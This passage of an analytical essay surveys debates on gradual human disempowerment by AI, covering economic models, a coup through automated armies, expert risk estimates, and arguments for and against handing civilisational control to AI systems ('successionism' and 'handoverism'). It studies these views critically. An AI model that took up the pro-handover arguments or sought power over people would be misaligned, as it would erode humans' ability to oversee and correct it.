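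Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If human wealth grew by 6% a year instead of 3%, after 50 years it would buy about 60% more land and energy than at the start. If better technology cut the land and energy each person needed by about 2% a year, people could keep up with rising prices even if their wealth grew by 3%. The result depends on how fast human wealth grows compared with the cost of necessities, and the AI share of the economy matters only through its effect on these. Land ownership also matters, because a family that owns its house and fields doesn't have to buy them again when prices rise, provided that the law still protects its title and taxes don't force it to sell.

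Duvenaud doubts that owners would be left alone. He thinks the first stage could be very pleasant, with cheap goods, excellent services and perhaps a long period when nobody has much reason to disempower people further. The danger comes after the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. Ten or a hundred "legacy" humans might then be living on an acre of land whose energy could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that many would find more sympathetic or more deserving. The rest of society might come to see the human household as "criminally decadent". Duvenaud points out that people already defend property taxes by arguing that they push older owners out of houses too big for them and make room for young families.

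Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, objected that Earth holds a negligible part of the resources in space, so AI systems could expand elsewhere and leave people a share of the planet under some permanent agreement. Duvenaud asked who would make the agreement. He compared humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows plot by plot, someone will eventually live next door and want the last bit of land. On this view, people's safety depends on worldwide coordination that starts while they still have influence over its terms. Duvenaud admits that such coordination is frightening too, since it could make a bad arrangement permanent.

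### Aligned advisers and concentrated power

If people had AI systems that really served them, those systems could presumably foresee this, warn their users and help them organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it would be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with some wars. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI systems that could organise an effective protest against the government. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everybody else had a restricted version.

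In this second doubt, the threat comes from the people who control AI. Duvenaud himself thinks the likeliest future is a period of gradual disempowerment that ends in something faster, such as a coup. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade many officers and soldiers, but with an automated army, controlling the software might be enough. The six claims would then explain how a society became easy to take over. People outside the ruling group would keep their property rights only as long as that group chose to respect them.

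Competition between countries might make disempowered people worse off. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Duvenaud described a reply to this work at a conference he helped to organise. It used a game-theory model in which two rival powers reach a stable state and still spend heavily on their citizens' welfare. So competition doesn't always strip welfare away, though the model covers only two powers.

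### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out much of what societies do. In his reading, the feedback in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues only makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would organise, others would organise against them, and countries would adopt AI at different speeds, so the path could branch or reverse.

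Jedlička puts particular weight on expectations. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI could likewise change events before AI has replaced anybody. People who expected to lose their jobs and influence might fight over the technology while employers and governments still needed them. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society set off by the expectation that very advanced AI is coming.

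This is a fair criticism of how smooth the predicted decline is. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. That assumes economic and military competition is stronger than politics, and they support the assumption mainly with historical comparisons, which can't settle how strong each force would be. Conflict wouldn't necessarily help people, though. Duvenaud's forecast includes plenty of unrest, which gives governments a reason to take away political freedom. The timing of resistance probably matters most, because strikes work only while someone still needs the strikers' labor.

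### What experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. They rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years, each judging only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy".

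A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one if organisations took no extra measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and the rest, including loss of human agency, were between 5% and 10%. Two of the five were related to loss of agency. These were the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment, at about 11% each. One anonymous expert gave loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophe without extra measures and 5% with them, and wrote that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment.

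These numbers are weak evidence about whether people could live off their property for a century. The study's definition of lost agency includes individuals who feel disempowered or grow mentally weaker from relying on AI. Five years is a short time for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that these specialists have no record of accurate forecasting.

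Some individuals give much higher figures. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. His estimate is a personal judgement and covers every route to disaster, including a sudden takeover. He said it would be only 5% or 10% if he valued the flourishing of whatever won the competition for its own sake.

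## 2025 and 2026: is losing control bad even for people who live well?

Suppose Barnett is right about property and law, and people stay rich and safe for good. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relative disempowerment in the economy would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen.

They are less critical of a human culture that flourishes on the margins, and worry mainly about what could follow. People already fall for addictive content, harmful ideologies and self-destructive customs, and would have less power to keep these in check. But that is a danger to how well people live, so it doesn't arise if they live well permanently.

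Even if nobody felt the economic loss, humanity would still be unable to do things it could otherwise have done. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss is of the ability to choose, so a humanity that kept control and decided to leave the rest of the galaxy empty would presumably have lost nothing, although it would have achieved no more than one that had lost control. How bad it is to lose that ability then depends partly on what happens to the resources. If the AI systems' incomprehensible calculations were really the thoughts of billions of happy minds, the future might be worth as much as any that humans would have chosen.

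Their comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America seems to support a harsher verdict, since few people would call those peoples' position acceptable just because their artists have better tools. But settlers took the land through war, broken treaties and forced removal, and many Indigenous communities are still poorer than their neighbours. Neither would be true of a peaceful handover that left everyone rich. Indigenous nations have also mostly campaigned to control their own land, schools and courts, not to run the United States or Canada. Self-government evidently matters a great deal to people, but humanity could keep it and still lose its say over civilisation as a whole, as in Bales's example, where humans run the Earth and AI systems run the galaxy.

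### Krook's conservatorship

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. People who decide for themselves what job to take, whom to date or how to vote get worse results than people who ask the AI, so relying on one's own judgment starts to look irrational. Institutions also begin to prefer the AI's decisions. People who seldom decide anything lose the skill of deciding, along with critical thinking and even the ability to care for one another. Krook compares the result to placing the entire human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot decide in their own interests.

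Krook holds that no reward could make up for this, and uses the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh, claimed that enslaved people were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Krook thinks a captive's happiness is never quite real, and cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy".

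Douglass's answer works against Fitzhugh because enslaved people were wretched, but it leaves open the case of people who live well. Slavery also involved whippings, forced labour and the sale of children, any of which would be enough to condemn it. A fairer test is a slave whose kind master never interferes. Many people would still object because the master could interfere at any time, a condition Bales calls domination. Krook relies on the same idea when he describes a free person as someone who isn't subject to another's arbitrary power.

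A woman in a comfortable AI-run world might choose her own work, friends and beliefs, and ignore her AI assistant when she likes, even though no human has a say over civilisation. Krook defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, from their own motives and without external control. By that definition, she would be at least as autonomous as most people today. His argument would apply to her only if the systems that run civilisation could also take over her life at any time. They probably could, since they can run everything else, but then the objection is to their power over her, not to her lack of influence over civilisation.

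Krook's claim that no reward could ever be enough is too strong. People give up much of their autonomy when they join an army or a monastery, and someone with severe dementia may be better off with a guardian. But his comparison contains a better argument. Courts don't appoint guardians for competent adults just because someone else would decide better. Likewise, even if AI had better judgment than everyone, that alone wouldn't entitle it to rule them.

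Some losses have little to do with power. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who had never run the game Pokémon Blue before but set a world record for a software-assisted run after spending a couple of days giving instructions to Anthropic's AI model Claude. People could keep all their political rights and still find that such achievements no longer meant much.

### Control over oneself and over others

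Some kinds of control may not be worth defending. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that self-control is usually good, but control over others, as in slavery, is not. Some forms of control over AI systems might therefore be wrong. The paper also describes a reply by Vacek, who favours limited but still considerable control over AI.

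Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, influence over the outside world is not enough for control, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook still goes hungry. It may not always be necessary either, since people could keep control of their food, homes and friendships without directing the AI systems around them.

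That would suit the woman in the example, but not everyone has goals like hers. Someone who wants above all to end cruelty to animals everywhere can't do so within a comfortable private life, so having no say over civilisation means losing control of what matters most to them. Whether losing influence harms someone who is otherwise well off therefore depends partly on how far their concerns extend beyond their own life.

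### Barnett's moral case

Barnett thinks that a decline in human power could be good. Barnett compares it to the decline of the aristocracy, which hardly anyone regrets because aristocrats were never the only people who mattered. Humans may one day be in a similar position if AI systems are moral patients with goals of their own. Barnett also compares AI systems to children, whom most people are glad to see grow up and pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully. Hanson calls AI systems descendants too, but Barnett's argument depends on their interests counting, not on their inheriting anything from us.

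If the AIs have no morally important interests, little of the moral case is left. Barnett thinks it would be hard to be confident that systems as complex as a human brain had no inner life, at least for anyone who accepts functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. The blogger Scott Alexander is less sure. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that today's AI systems have nothing like them. He would also be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals rather than something like a hive mind. He adds that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics, but not necessarily to make music. A future full of AIs with morally important interests might therefore still lack much of what people value.

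Humanity's position also differs from the aristocracy's because commoners already existed and had claims against their rulers, while most of the AI systems that might inherit the future don't exist yet. Some of Barnett's critics argue that failing to create a being cannot wrong it, whereas people alive now strongly prefer that humanity continue. Many utilitarians would reject this argument because they count the happiness of possible beings as a reason to create them. But the critics' objection fits Bales's distinction between accepting a mixed society that already exists and choosing to create one.

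Barnett also assumes an impartial ethics, in which it makes no difference whether a good life is human or artificial. Nina Panickssery rejects this in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers. She wouldn't let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She asks readers to imagine that chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She could accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next and nobody replaced a whole generation at once.

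One commenter replied that humans also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents, and that decent people try to suppress it. Another answered that people can drop harmful urges and keep preferences that don't conflict with anything else they value. The first responded that a world with no room for sentient AI would have much less joy and variety. Panickssery can reasonably refuse to let anyone replace her family. But loving one's own children more than other people's doesn't justify denying the others a vote, so her preference is a much better reason to oppose extinction than to insist that humans keep most of the power.

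Trade matters less to the moral case. If trade leaves people better off, Barnett can say that AI systems gain their freedom without making humans poorer. But humans would still lose power, like an aristocrat who kept his income but lost his seat in parliament. Few people think the aristocrat was wronged, because he had held power over others who never agreed to it. If AI systems turned out not to be moral patients, humans who lost their influence would have a far better complaint.

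### Accepting extinction

Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy, though his position is easily mistaken for approval of it. He argues only that extinction wouldn't destroy all future value if an AI civilisation carried on. Someone can accept that humans will have less influence and still want all of them to live.

Some people go further. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it further. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher from a major AI company said it was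 fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Not everyone there agreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool, and a biologist hoped that humans would merge with machines, though only a select group would make it through. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" hides the ambition to merge with machines. Many people who want our biological species replaced reject AI successors because they want the successors to be transformed humans.

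Vox's reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This answers Faggella only in part, since conscious machines would presumably be valuable to themselves too. The article shows that some people who build AI hold views like Faggella's, but not how many, because it covers a gathering of people interested in the idea.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit tries to explain the appeal of the idea that AI should replace humanity. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to see themselves as good. Many are also sad at the thought that their abilities will become obsolete. Kulveit argues that this discomfort helps spread any story in which replacing humanity is heroic or inevitable. Such stories can draw on existing themes, such as contempt for human failings, the campaign against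 prejudice based on species, and the comparison of AI to children.

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but in his essay he expressly sets aside whether it is true and asks why it spreads. One commenter called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and said that someone could write a similar essay about fear of AI. Kulveit replied that he had partly similar concerns about that too. An idea can comfort people and still be true, so his account gives AI developers a reason to double-check their arguments but not to reject them. Kulveit's criticism of how successionists argue is more relevant to whether they are right. He says they often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good.

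### Choosing a handover

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) accepts much of that criticism in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger worries about profit-seeking AI taking over by default, and instead wants people to deliberately give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think hard about ethics and change their minds in response to good arguments. Such systems might be more virtuous than people, reason better and decide faster. People would hand decisions only to systems with consistent preferences, and only after strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming. The systems would first have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advise on larger ones. One route would be to give AI systems political rights, and they could then outvote humans because there would be more of them.

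Bentham's Bulldog denies that lost human influence is a decisive objection to disempowerment. Humans could keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. Democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, since few people object that children can't vote and nobody demands a referendum on cancer treatments. If nearly all future minds are digital, human rule might exclude far more beings from power than AI rule would.

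The argument relies heavily on guesses about value. Suppose the best possible world is worth 100. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10, and that a world nobody steered by moral values would be worth less than 1. Then a handover with a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would have an expected value of 2, more than twice that of the unsteered world. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble and asks for much better evidence first. But anyone who accepted the guesses would have to prefer the gamble to carrying on without a handover. If a failed handover could fill space with suffering, its value could be far below zero, and the same calculation might favor carrying on without one.

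People in San Francisco's AI industry often call support for this sort of plan "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found it alarmingly common there, although most of its supporters want humanity to survive. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Teslo put support at 30% to 40% of the AI safety community. That figure is Teslo's impression three weeks after moving to the city, not a survey result.

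AI leaders have mostly disowned the idea in public. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that the view was common inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds this denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, while Williams thinks Amodei's own writing gives good reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is worse or unstable. If he is right, people can't choose a future in which they build such systems and stay in charge of them.

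### Consent, reversibility and a human veto

Teslo asks where most of humanity would get to consent. At present, people would probably refuse. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control, though some may simply fear what it would do otherwise. The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer to the question when it asked just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports that Americans don't see these futures as positive. But people may reject a utopia because they don't believe the promises, not because they would mind losing influence if the promises came true.

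Some critics would judge a handover differently if people had consented to it. Kulveit says in his essay on successionism that a much wiser humanity might one day choose a handover after proper reflection, and that this would be very different from a handover forced on people by competition. But in a gradual process, nobody is ever asked to decide on the handover as a whole. A manager who lets an AI system choose suppliers has agreed only to that. Kulveit also warns that AI may learn to persuade people faster than it makes progress in ethics. He points out that some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o have already campaigned for AI rights after growing attached to the model. A vote on a handover would be hard to trust if it followed years of advice from the AI systems that stood to gain.

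Even if everyone alive sincerely agreed to a handover, their agreement couldn't bind people born later unless those people could reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters also let others decide. But voters can remove their representatives, whereas humans couldn't remove AI systems that controlled the law and outvoted them. The proposal rules out "lock-in", but this only requires the AI systems to stay willing to revise their own values, not that people be able to take power back. If people could take it back, the arrangement would be delegation and not the permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They would need more than a legal right, though, because if Krook is correct about fading skills, people might after a few generations be unable to run what they had reclaimed.

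A permanent human veto would preserve some influence, because humanity could still block plans even if it could no longer make them. Under Bales's definition, people who could really use it would not be disenfranchised. But a veto can fall out of use. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, although the power still exists. People who couldn't understand a proposal without asking an AI system about it might likewise approve everything. And if AI systems were moral patients, a human veto over all their affairs would look like the kind of control over others that Nyholm objects to.

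A veto over what happens on Earth would be easier to defend, and it resembles the offer to let humans keep the solar system. A commenter on Panickssery's essay proposed giving people with ordinary human values a larger share, everything within a billion light years. If AI systems could reach ten billion light years, as another commenter estimated, humans would have about a thousandth of the reachable volume, still far more than they could use. But another commenter pointed out that dividing up territory can't settle some disagreements. Someone who objects to factory farms in one part of the universe won't accept vegans in another part as compensation.
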